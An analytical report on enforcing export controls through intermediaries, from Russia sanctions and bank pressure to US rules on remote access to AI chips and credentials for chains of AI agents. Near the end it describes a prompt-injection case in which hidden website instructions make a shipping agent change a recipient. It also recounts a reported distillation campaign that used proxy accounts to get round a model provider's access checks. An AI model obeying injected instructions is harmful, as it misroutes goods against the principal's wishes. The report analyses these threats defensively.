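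The staff wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to bring more cases for "knowing" violations when a firm fails to investigate red flags properly and a violation follows. They also wanted periodic outside reviews of compliance programmes. The red-flag proposal would give firms less reason to avoid asking questions, but its effect would depend on how unusual a sales pattern must be to count as a red flag. If every busy distributor counts as one, manufacturers may drop small buyers, much as banks drop customers to reduce their own risk.

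### A promise not to re-export

Since March 2024, EU exporters have had to include a "no re-export to Russia" clause in contracts for high-priority goods and some others, such as aircraft parts and firearms. Sales to a few partner countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. The contract must provide a remedy if the buyer breaks the promise, and the exporter must report any breach it discovers to its national authority.

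The Commission's model clause also asks the buyer to use its best efforts to stop resellers further along the chain from defeating the purpose of the ban. This is a flow-down duty, but it weakens after the first buyer, which makes a firm promise only about its own conduct.

Suppose a German company sells a machine tool to a trader in Central Asia for 300,000 euros, under a contract that sets a 200,000 euro penalty for re-export to Russia. The German company probably won't find out if the machine crosses the border. If it does find out, it can sue the trader, who may have 10,000 euros in the bank and a new company ready. The penalty clause works better against an established distributor that wants to keep buying for years. The distributor would fear losing its supplier, much as a respondent bank fears losing its dollar account.

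In June 2024 the EU required parent companies to use their best efforts to ensure that subsidiaries outside the EU don't undermine the sanctions. A parent can appoint its subsidiary's managers and read its accounts, so it has much more influence than an exporter has over an independent buyer. The rule takes account of how much control the parent really has, which local law or a hostile minority shareholder may limit. That is fair to the parent, but a reluctant one could argue that it lacked the control to do more.

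National authorities enforce these duties, and a count of missing clauses would be a poor measure of diversion. Better evidence comes from April 2026, when the EU first used its "anti-circumvention tool", a power to restrict exports of particular goods to an entire country. The European Commission accused the Kyrgyz Republic of a "systematic and persistent failure" to stop certain machine tools and telecommunications equipment from the EU reaching Russia. Goods of this kind were already largely subject to the clause. The promises evidently didn't stop the trade, although it might have been larger without them.

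A restriction on the whole country removes the need to identify the dishonest buyer, but it also restricts honest Kyrgyz factories that want the same machines. The EU still relies on promises in other cases. The April package also requires EU owners who sell tankers to include a "no Russia" clause and carry out checks. Such a clause should work better for tankers than for chips, because outsiders can track a ship by its number long after the sale.

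### Threatening the banks

On 22 December 2023 the United States turned to foreign banks, with an executive order that allowed the Treasury to sanction those that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the group of Russian customers the order covered. A bank could lose its correspondent accounts in the United States even if it hadn't known what a payment was for.

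The order meets the conditions under which a gatekeeper should respond. A large bank in Istanbul or Shanghai would lose far more by being excluded from the dollar system than it can earn in fees on a shipment of circuit boards. It also can't plead ignorance, so it can't protect itself by not asking questions. And a shipment usually involves a payment, whoever sells the goods.

Banks in Turkey, China and the UAE soon began to refuse, return or delay payments involving Russia, and some Russian exporters waited weeks or months for their money. Turkey's exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. China's exports to Russia fell in March 2024 for the first time since mid-2022. The timing suggests that the banks' actions caused these declines, but Turkey had already restricted some re-exports in 2023, and Russian demand was also changing.

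The effect also faded, at least in China, whose exports to Russia rose slightly over 2024 as a whole. Traders turned to small regional banks with no American business to lose, and to payment agents who moved the money for a commission. Again, intermediaries with little to lose had appeared at the point in the chain where liability fell. The EU has since acted against such intermediaries. Its April 2026 package bans dealings with agents who help Russian payments get round the sanctions, and its July package targets the A7 payment network and 14 crypto companies in six countries.

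Some banks change course when a government names them. In April the EU listed four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, and delisted five foreign financial companies that had promised to stop the activities it had listed them for. These are also promises, but the EU can easily list the companies again. Both measures also applied directly to the companies involved, so nobody had to pass the duty on.

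### When the goods arrive but cost more

The oil price cap was meant to allow exports, so continued oil sales are the wrong test of whether it worked. People who call the sanctions a failure usually cite those sales, along with the chips that still reach Russia. Liboreiro reports that Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 24 per cent in 2025, to its lowest level since 2020. A stronger rouble and weak demand contributed to the fall, as did sanctions, but these included direct US measures against Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. The fall therefore doesn't show that attestations started working.

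The import figures for chips measure value, so they can rise even when fewer chips arrive. If the value of imports falls by 10 per cent while prices rise by 30 per cent, the quantity falls by about 31 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.3 = 0.69). The trade total also leaves out the harm from delays and substitution. A factory may have to wait three months for a part, or redesign a circuit around a Chinese chip that fails more often.

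BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, has estimated that prices of restricted Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average from 2021 to 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere. If Russia would otherwise have seen the same 9 per cent rise, it paid a premium of about 72 per cent (1.87 ÷ 1.09 = 1.72).

Comparing Russia with other buyers is a strength because it controls for changes in world prices. But customs data give only total value and quantity, so the calculated price is an average across all goods under a customs code. If Russia used to buy cheap chips from China and now also buys expensive ones there that it formerly got from Europe, the average rises even if Russia pays no premium. Exporters may also misstate prices to move money or avoid attention. Prices for the same model number, sold to Russian and other customers in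 the same month, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until someone collects them on a large scale, 72 per cent is a plausible estimate, but the evidence that a premium exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

The premium Russia pays is also income for whoever sells it the goods. A reseller that normally makes 10,000 dollars on a 100,000-dollar shipment could make 82,000 by selling it to Russia at a premium of 72 per cent, before paying for detours and false papers. So the more the controls raise the price, the more the next reseller can gain by not asking where the goods are going.

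## What does the record predict for controls on rented computing power?

A company that rents AI chips can use them from another country without taking delivery. Officials designed export controls for goods that cross borders, so renting left a gap. To close it, the United States proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required a licence for chips that will give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power remotely.

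Both designs depend on knowing who the end user is, and a rental can pass through as many parties as a sale. But the owner of a rented chip still has the chip and can measure its use and switch it off, which the seller of a server cannot do after the sale.

### From the building to the person who runs a job

In a hypothetical data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, the country's main data-centre hub, one company owns the building. An operator owns the servers and leases them to a cloud provider, which sells their use by the hour. A reseller in Singapore buys the use of 1,000 chips and divides it among smaller customers. One of these, the tenant, trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. Another company may buy that access and resell it to people who can't open an account themselves.

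| Party | What it sells | What it can observe | What it must learn from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Space, power and cooling | Electricity use and visitors | Who uses the servers |
| Operator | Whole servers, often for months | Power, network traffic and the state of the machines | The cloud provider's customers |
| Cloud provider | Chip time | Accounts, payments, logins and chips per account | The people behind the reseller's account |
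| Reseller | Chip time bought in bulk | Its own customers' accounts and payments | Who owns those customers |
| Tenant | Access to a model | Requests and answers | Who is behind an account that resells access |

A large cloud company may own the building and servers and sell directly to tenants, which shortens the chain to one or two links. The chain is longest among smaller operators that lease from one another.

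### Identifying the customer: the 2024 proposal

Besides requiring the identification programmes and yearly certificates described earlier, the 2024 proposal would have made US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification duty came from President Trump's January 2021 order, and the reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the reporting duty's original basis. The rest of the proposal was still not final in March 2025, and the government later chose a different design.

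The proposal's one clear advantage was that it applied to small accounts too, so a customer couldn't have avoided identification by renting a little from each of several US providers. But it wouldn't have covered a Malaysian operator that buys American chips and rents them out itself.

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate didn't act on it. The House passed a new version in January 2026, which will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its present term ends on 3 January 2027.

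### Licensing the chips: the 2026 rule

A Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't import, because of how the government defined an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that export rules don't cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau confirmed this conclusion in 2014.

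The new rule narrows that position by controlling chips according to their future use. Section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip performance used in US export rules. The rule applies to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Shanghai firm counts. It also covers "indirect" access, which includes access by a reseller's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review licence applications case by case.

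The duty stays with the chip after the first sale. If an operator installs 2,000 chips for local banks and later rents 1,000 of the most powerful ones to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original export, and to US chips inside foreign-made servers. This improves on the contract clauses in the Russia sanctions, because the duty doesn't end when a reseller fails to pass it on. However, it applies to a later owner only if that owner knows about the prohibited use.

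Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government can't easily retrieve chips from Malaysia, but it can refuse to license the next shipment. This threat should deter operators that plan to expand more than those that already have all the chips they want.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as one. Three sites that each rent 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips to Chinese companies exceed the limit only if they are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might therefore keep all its customers and still comply by disconnecting its sites from each other.

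The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or posts to show people, because the bureau doesn't consider them the same security threat.

A separate part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them remotely. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. Officials need much less information to apply this part, since it depends on the destination and the buyer. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions or lose their standing under US export rules.

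### How much is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 759.5$$

It takes 760 H100s, or 95 standard eight-chip servers, to cross the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

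A customer just below the line can still do serious work but would find it hard to keep up with the best models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 759 H100s, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes failed runs and earlier experiments, and the leading laboratories now use far more computing power.

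A threshold also gives customers a reason to divide their orders. US banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and customers have long split deposits to stay below that limit. Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986, and banks must add up the cash transactions they know one person made in a day. A company that wants 3,000 H100s could similarly rent 750 from each of four operators. Each would supply 11.85 million TPP, just under the threshold, and could identify the customer correctly without knowing about the other three. The operators might also not notice if the customer used its own software to link the four sites.

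Splitting a purchase to stay under a threshold is harder with chips than with cash. Two deposits of 9,000 dollars are worth as much as one of 18,000, but chips training one large model exchange data constantly, and connections between cities are much slower than cables inside a building. Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic, though usually with some loss of speed. Running a finished model for many users, or trying out many small ones, is easy to divide. The threshold should therefore work better against a single large training run than against other uses.

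It is also unclear how to count rented computing power. If 12 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, the total is about 19 million TPP, but no single customer comes near the 12 million threshold. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Another customer might rent 2,000 chips for eight hours a day, which exceeds the threshold during those hours but averages only 667 chips over the full day. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up among the main subjects for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

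### What the operator can see and stop

Companies that rent out chips by the hour already record how many each account uses for billing. The count comes from the companies' own machines, so a customer can't falsify it with a signed statement. The companies can also measure power and network traffic. A large training run tends to keep hundreds of chips busy day and night for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a service that answers users' questions is usually busier at some hours than others. A customer can disguise these patterns, but only by wasting chip time it pays for.

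Renting also gives the operator more chances to notice a problem than a seller has. If a seller has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a false buyer before shipping, the buyer succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An operator with the same chance at each monthly review would miss a false customer throughout a five-month training run 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). This assumes that each review uses fresh evidence instead of the same ownership papers.

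Late discovery is still useful for rented computing because the operator can stop a run partway through, whereas a correspondent bank that questions a payment after it has gone through can't undo it. An operator that closes the account on day 60 of a 150-day run denies the customer the remaining 90 days. The customer may have copied the unfinished model and could continue elsewhere, but it would first have to find another several hundred chips.

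Governments can use the same control. On 24 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed (the Singaporean cloud company under investigation) and six related entities to its trade blacklist. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Such an instruction can stop the use of chips already installed, whereas blacklisting a buyer doesn't switch off servers it has already resold.

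All this depends on the operator being willing to look. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, 760 H100s bring in about 13.3 million dollars a year, so the operator earns about 1.1 million dollars for each month it doesn't notice a problem. An operator that leases out whole servers for a year may also hand over full control of them, and the owner of the building may be able to monitor little more than electricity use. Rented chips are still much easier to monitor than shipped ones, but only for whoever runs the machines, and that party may not be the one with the legal duty or the best records.

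### What a reseller hides

Suppose the Singaporean reseller with 1,000 H100s lets three Chinese-owned firms use 800 of them. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.6 million. The cloud provider sees a single customer in Singapore that uses 1,000 chips and pays on time. It may notice that one job occupies 500 chips, but not whose job it is. The provider can therefore use metering to measure how much computing power the reseller uses, but not to identify the firms using it.

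Separate accounts would help, as FATF suggests for money transfer companies. A cloud provider could require a reseller to open one sub-account for each of its customers. The provider could then count each customer's chips and close one account without cutting off the others. The names would still come from the reseller, which may not want to reveal its customers to a supplier that could sell to them directly. An independent auditor could hold the names instead, preferably one that the reseller doesn't choose.

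Privacy also limits what a provider can check. A provider can count chips without reading anyone's data, but it might have to inspect code, trade secrets or medical records to find out what the chips are doing. Cloud contracts and privacy laws restrict such inspection. Some chips, including the H100, can also encrypt the data they are processing so that the operator can't read it.

This limit matters because recommender systems are exempt. A Chinese online shop could rent 2,000 H100s and say it uses them to recommend products. The operator can confirm the number of chips, but the exemption depends on their purpose, and the same chips could train a language model. Without inspecting the workload, the operator has little evidence beyond the pattern of use and the customer's word. Random inspections by assigned auditors, as in the Gujarat pollution trial, would provide stronger evidence if customers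 accepted them as a condition of the exemption.

### Verifying where a chip is

Location verification is meant to detect chips that have left the data centre. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip to a server in Singapore takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, a range that includes Johor and excludes China. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer.

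This check doesn't rely on the intermediaries. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case couldn't have produced the signatures unless someone had extracted the keys. But the method locates the chip, not its user. A chip in Johor passes every time, even if a customer in Shanghai is using it, so location verification addresses smuggling but does almost nothing about remote access.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for advanced chips and make sellers report signs of diversion. It has the same 3 January 2027 deadline as the cloud bill. The four changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule don't include location verification. Nvidia has developed optional location software but opposes built-in "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them. Customers may also distrust a chip that reports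 its position to a foreign company. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over such concerns in July 2025.

### Reselling the model instead of the machine

A company can also benefit from restricted chips by using a model that someone else runs on them. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers wanted the answers for "distillation", or training one model on the output of another.

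According to Anthropic, the developers gained access through proxy services that resell access to models. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which could pass for one keen person's usage.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing requests, network addresses and other traces across accounts, and it caught MiniMax's while it was still under way. This supports both sides of the comparison between renting and selling, because identity checks on accounts failed thousands of times but the company running the model could still see the pattern and act on it. It acted only after millions of exchanges. This description comes from Anthropic itself, which competes with the three developers and favours tighter chip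 controls.

A limit measured in TPP would barely restrict this kind of access. If each exchange kept one H100 busy for ten seconds (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would take about 44,000 chip-hours, or two and a half days on 760 chips. It is also unclear whether selling a model's answers counts as giving "indirect access" to computing power. The answers may be worth far more to a competitor than the chip time that produced them.

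### Objections to the rule

Companies have good reason to complain about uncertainty. The rule took effect the day it was published, two months before the comment period ends, so operators must comply before anyone has settled how to count. Morrison Foerster also calls the government's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 opinion might now have to defend deals it had thought lawful. In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for clearer guidance and more support for companies.

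The Bureau of Industry and Security, already short of officers abroad, may find the rule harder to apply because it didn't draft it. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

Southeast Asian governments object more to the cost of compliance and to being accused without evidence than to compliance itself. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse". His position is reasonable on smuggling, but it doesn't address the concern about remote use, which involves no re-export.

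Malaysia has a lot at stake, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investment hadn't left but that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. An unnamed former project manager guessed that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Mustaffa's other sources expected data centres with a broader range of customers to suffer less.

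The US was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia over the same period, with about 60 billion ringgit against China's 38 billion, so the Malaysian government has a reason to cooperate. But The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts conditions on American companies but refuses to stop Chinese ones from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His remarks mostly concern factories, but US officials need the same government's consent to visit a data centre.

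The rule may be too weak to protect security. It leaves each customer room to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, exempts a use that operators can't easily verify, and depends on what companies know. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The government has also been willing to license some chips for China itself. A January 2026 policy in the Federal Register requires, among other conditions, that shipments of a product to China and Macau don't exceed half of what US customers receive. Someone who thinks Chinese developers should have no advanced chips will find both policies too generous.

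But if the threshold were cut to a tenth of its present level, or 76 H100s, operators would have to trace the owners of many ordinary start-ups, and some operators would probably refuse foreign customers altogether. A better first step might be to have operators report mid-sized rentals to one authority, which could add up orders placed with different operators.

### The five predictions applied

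1. **Copied checks add little: untested.** The chip maker, the server maker and the operator all have to consider who will use a data centre, and all three will probably rely on the operator's customer list. The Supermicro case suggests that this is risky, but nobody seems to have tested cloud resellers as Findley and colleagues tested company-formation firms. Researchers could ask several hundred resellers for 100 chips each, in the name of invented companies with different owners.

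2. **Evaders move to the weakest link: supported.** Mustaffa writes that Chinese companies, unable to import advanced chips since 2022, reportedly turned to renting them in Southeast Asia. The proxy networks replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Neither case shows what the November rule will do, since it is only about two weeks old. If the prediction holds, more customers should rent just under 12 million TPP from several unconnected operators, or through companies whose parents are hard to trace.

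3. **Thinly capitalised intermediaries appear where liability falls: doubtful.** The operator of 95 H100 servers has equipment worth tens of millions of dollars and can't disappear overnight, as a shell company can. It also wants more chips. The prediction is more plausible for resellers and proxy services, which need little more than accounts and a website. But Anthropic's proxies apparently arose because some customers couldn't buy directly, and there is no sign that liability had anything to do with it.

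4. **Knowledge standards reward not asking: untested.** The new rule pulls in both directions. A licence is necessary only if the party knows about the prohibited use, but the bureau also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers. For the exporter, what counts is its knowledge at the time of the transaction, so it has a reason to ask before the sale and little reason to ask again in the spring. A comparison of how often sellers and operators renew their checks would be informative, because an operator remains responsible for later changes of use.

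5. **Heavier liability leads to exit as well as to better checks: early support for exit, while better checks are untested.** Lenders and investors are already wary of projects with Chinese customers, though the evidence is a handful of interviews. Some of this withdrawal is what the rule intends. It would go too far if operators also dropped Chinese online shops that qualify for the exemption, or small tenants far below the threshold, because proving their status costs more than their business is worth. Licence applications after 17 February 2027 should give the first indication of how many operators would rather check these customers than lose them.

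## Can a chain of AI agents carry proof of who authorised what?

A rented chip stays in one building under one operator, but when AI agents hand work to one another, the last agent may never have dealt with the firm it is working for. It needs to verify which firm that is, what the firm permitted, and whether the earlier agents did their work properly. Existing cryptography can largely establish identity and permission, but it is much less useful for checking the work.

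### One shipment, three agents

A pump maker in Hamburg asks its AI agent to ship 40 pumps to Mombasa by 20 January for no more than 6,000 euros. This coordinating agent hires a booking agent run by a freight company. The booking agent finds space on a ship and hires a customs agent run by a customs broker. The customs agent submits the export declaration through an online filing service where the pump maker has an account.

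The easiest way to arrange this is to give every agent the account's password. The filing service would accept the declaration because the password is correct, but it would have no record of the chain and couldn't tell whether the pump maker, one of the agents or a thief had sent it. Every agent, including the customs agent, would also have full power over the account and could read and change every other declaration on it.

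### A record of who handed over the task

Many websites let a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, for instance so a calendar can read an airline booking. They usually do this through a standard called OAuth 2.0. The application receives a token, which is a digital pass that identifies the user, lists what the application may do and expires after a set time.

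*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, extends this to chains. An agent exchanges the token it has received for a new one at an authorisation server. The new token names that agent as the current actor and can list the agents that acted before it. When the customs agent reaches the filing service, its token can therefore name the pump maker and all three agents.

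Under the standard, the filing service must consider only the token's main contents and the current actor when it decides whether to allow access. The names of earlier actors are "informational only". If the pump maker had fallen out with the freight company, the filing service could see the freight company's agent in the history but couldn't refuse the declaration on that ground. An investigator can still use the names afterwards. Payment messages have a similar weakness, since including the payer's name gives banks information without ensuring that anyone acts on it.

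The record also doesn't limit what the agents may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a delegation chain from narrowing the permissions passed along it. An authorisation server can issue a token with fewer permissions at each exchange, but the standard has no built-in calculation that reduces them every time.

The three agents also belong to three companies, which may use different authorisation servers. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no production-ready standard for tracing a chain of several agents back to a human in a way every server along it can verify. Engineers have submitted drafts to fill this gap. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format for naming actors across organisations. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six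 ways to preserve the chain. In the June version, they distinguish chains that agents merely declare from chains that others can verify, and let agents disclose all or part of the history. That version lapses on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

There is a commercial reason for partial disclosure. The booking agent's owner may not want the pump maker to learn which customs broker it uses, just as a distributor may refuse to name its customers. A format that requires every name gives the best evidence, but companies may be less willing to adopt it.

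### Permissions that can only shrink

A macaroon is a credential whose permissions its holder can restrict but not expand. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed it for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014), long before today's AI agents.

In the shipping example, the filing service keeps a secret key, *K*. It issues the pump maker a credential with an identifying number and a signature calculated from *K* and that number. To restrict the credential, the pump maker adds a condition and calculates a new signature, using the old signature as the key. Each agent can then do the same before passing the credential on:

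$$s_0 = H(K, \text{number})$$
$$s_1 = H(s_0, \text{shipment 4471 only, until 20 January})$$
$$s_2 = H(s_1, \text{export declarations only})$$
$$s_3 = H(s_2, \text{from the broker's network only})$$

*H* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The customs agent receives all the conditions but only the last signature, *s*₃. It can add a fourth condition, but to remove the third it would need *s*₂, which it can't work out from *s*₃. The filing service holds *K*, so it can recalculate the whole sequence and detect any deleted condition. Nobody has to contact the service to create a narrower credential.

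| Holder | What an exchanged token shows | What the macaroon allows |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Acting for the pump maker: coordinating agent | Any filing for shipment 4471 until 20 January |
| Booking agent | Acting for the pump maker: booking agent. Earlier: coordinating agent | The same, but export declarations only |
| Customs agent | Acting for the pump maker: customs agent. Earlier: booking agent, coordinating agent | The same, but only from the broker's network |

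The exchanged token records names but doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's power, as the macaroon does at every step. However, the macaroon doesn't record who added each condition. It is also a bearer credential, so anyone who obtains it can use it within its conditions. Only the filing service can verify it, so the customs agent can't tell whether its copy is genuine until it tries to use it. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that other parties can check.

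Several designs from 2026 both name the agents in a chain and limit the permissions they can pass on. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the permission it hands over. The verifier works back from the last agent to the original authority, checking at each step that the signature is valid, the permission was not widened and nothing has been cancelled. If the pump maker withdraws the booking agent's permission, the customs agent's permission stops working too, even if the customs agent did nothing wrong. An exporter that stops trusting a distributor has no comparable way to disable goods the distributor has already resold.

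The extra calculation adds little data or delay. Prakash (2026) reports in *AIP* that each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes to the credential, so the three agents' chain would take up about a kilobyte. In a trial with real agents, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1 per cent of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, though these were the designer's own tests. The main obstacle is probably getting rival companies to adopt the same format.

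Narrowing each agent's permission doesn't limit what the agents can do in total. If the coordinating agent may spend 6,000 euros and authorises the booking agent and an insurance agent to spend 4,000 each, both have less power than the coordinating agent, but together they can spend 8,000. Customers who rent just under the chip threshold from several data centres exploit the same weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on such totals among the main unresolved gaps.

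One remedy is to keep a central record of the remaining budget. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent against the same company record that governs human staff, and reserving part of the budget before the agent may act. The second 4,000-euro request would then fail. But agents would have to consult the record each time, and avoiding that is one of the main advantages of macaroons.

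### Tying a payment to an instruction

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed instructions called mandates. The pump maker might sign one to pay a particular carrier 3,500 euros to ship one container to Mombasa. According to *Provable Authority*, the protocol ties the mandate to the transaction through a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If the booking agent raises the price to 4,500 euros, the code no longer matches. The protocol also returns a receipt.

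Other payment protocols deal with different parts of the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant authenticate an agent, and a protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe standardises the checkout.

A mandate is better evidence than a signed end-user statement because the person whose money is at stake signs it, and a merchant can compare it with the order. But it is evidence only of consent to pay. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), AP2 cannot check the quality of the work, hold payment until evidence arrives or recover money afterwards. The carrier could use the mandate to show that the pump maker agreed to pay for a container, but the pump maker couldn't use it to show that anyone had loaded the pumps.

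### How the main proposals differ

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on the login systems that websites already use. The user and the agent each have an identity token. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both of these, lists the agent's permissions and has an expiry time. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular user, and that the user granted the permission.

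South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. A computer can easily enforce "may write to shipment 4471", but "arrange the shipment sensibly" is harder to enforce because someone has to judge what falls within the task. They suggest that an AI system translate the user's plain-language wishes into precise resource limits, which the user then approves. They warn that users who face too many requests may approve them without reading, so a signature doesn't always show that the user understood what they signed.

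Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, want ways to link an agent to a legal person, certify its properties and give each running copy an identifier. They note that an ordinary OAuth token can't connect sub-agents to the agent that created them, but a shared identifier could. The link to a legal person need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the pump maker's name and reveal it only after an incident.

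The certifier also has to check what it certifies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Certificates for agents could become just as unreliable, particularly if the agents' owners choose the certifier, as the polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors.

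Tomašev and colleagues make the most extensive proposal for long chains, though it is a framework rather than a finished system. They want each agent to pass on only the permissions the next task requires and to verify the next agent's work. If responsibility becomes unclear, a "liability firebreak" would require an agent either to accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or to stop and ask a human for new authority.

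Their review of existing protocols shows significant gaps as of early 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. According to Prakash, neither protocol verifies an agent's identity.

| Proposal or protocol | Who is behind the agent | What the agent may do | Whether it did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
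| South and colleagues | Signed tokens link it to a user | Firm limits on resources, looser ones on tasks | Optional logs for a later audit |
| Chan and colleagues | A link to a legal person, which can stay private | Certificates can list its tools and autonomy | Incident reports and ways to undo mistakes |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Signed identities for people and agents | Permissions that shrink at each handover | Agreed evidence, signed reports and deposits |
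| MCP and A2A, early 2026 | Not verified | In MCP, full use of a tool or none | In A2A, no check after an agent marks a task complete |
| AP2 | A signed mandate from the payer | Spending within the mandate | Not covered |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is still at an early stage of its work on agent identity. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how organisations should identify and control agents that use their systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, and proposes a project to adapt existing access systems. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November conference session, *Advancing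 Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A company choosing a format today still has to guess which one its partners will accept.

### A valid token and a bad declaration

The declaration can be wrong even if the three agents have the best available credentials. Those credentials let the filing service verify that the pump maker started the chain, that each agent narrowed the permission, and that nobody has cancelled it.

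The customs agent might enter 400 pumps instead of 40. Or the carrier's website might contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to change the recipient, an attack called prompt injection. The booking agent would then pass the false name to the customs agent, and both would be using genuine permissions. *HDP* (2026) warns that agents cannot reliably tell a delegated instruction from an injected one. It proposes a signed record that traces every handover back to the human. This would expose an instruction from outside the chain, but not one that an authorised agent had already accepted.

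Some designs try to carry the purpose as well. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token includes a description of the human's intent. A description such as "Ship 40 pumps to our Mombasa distributor" would help the filing service spot a strange recipient. But a person or an AI system still has to compare the declaration with the description, and an AI system may get this wrong when the wording is vague.

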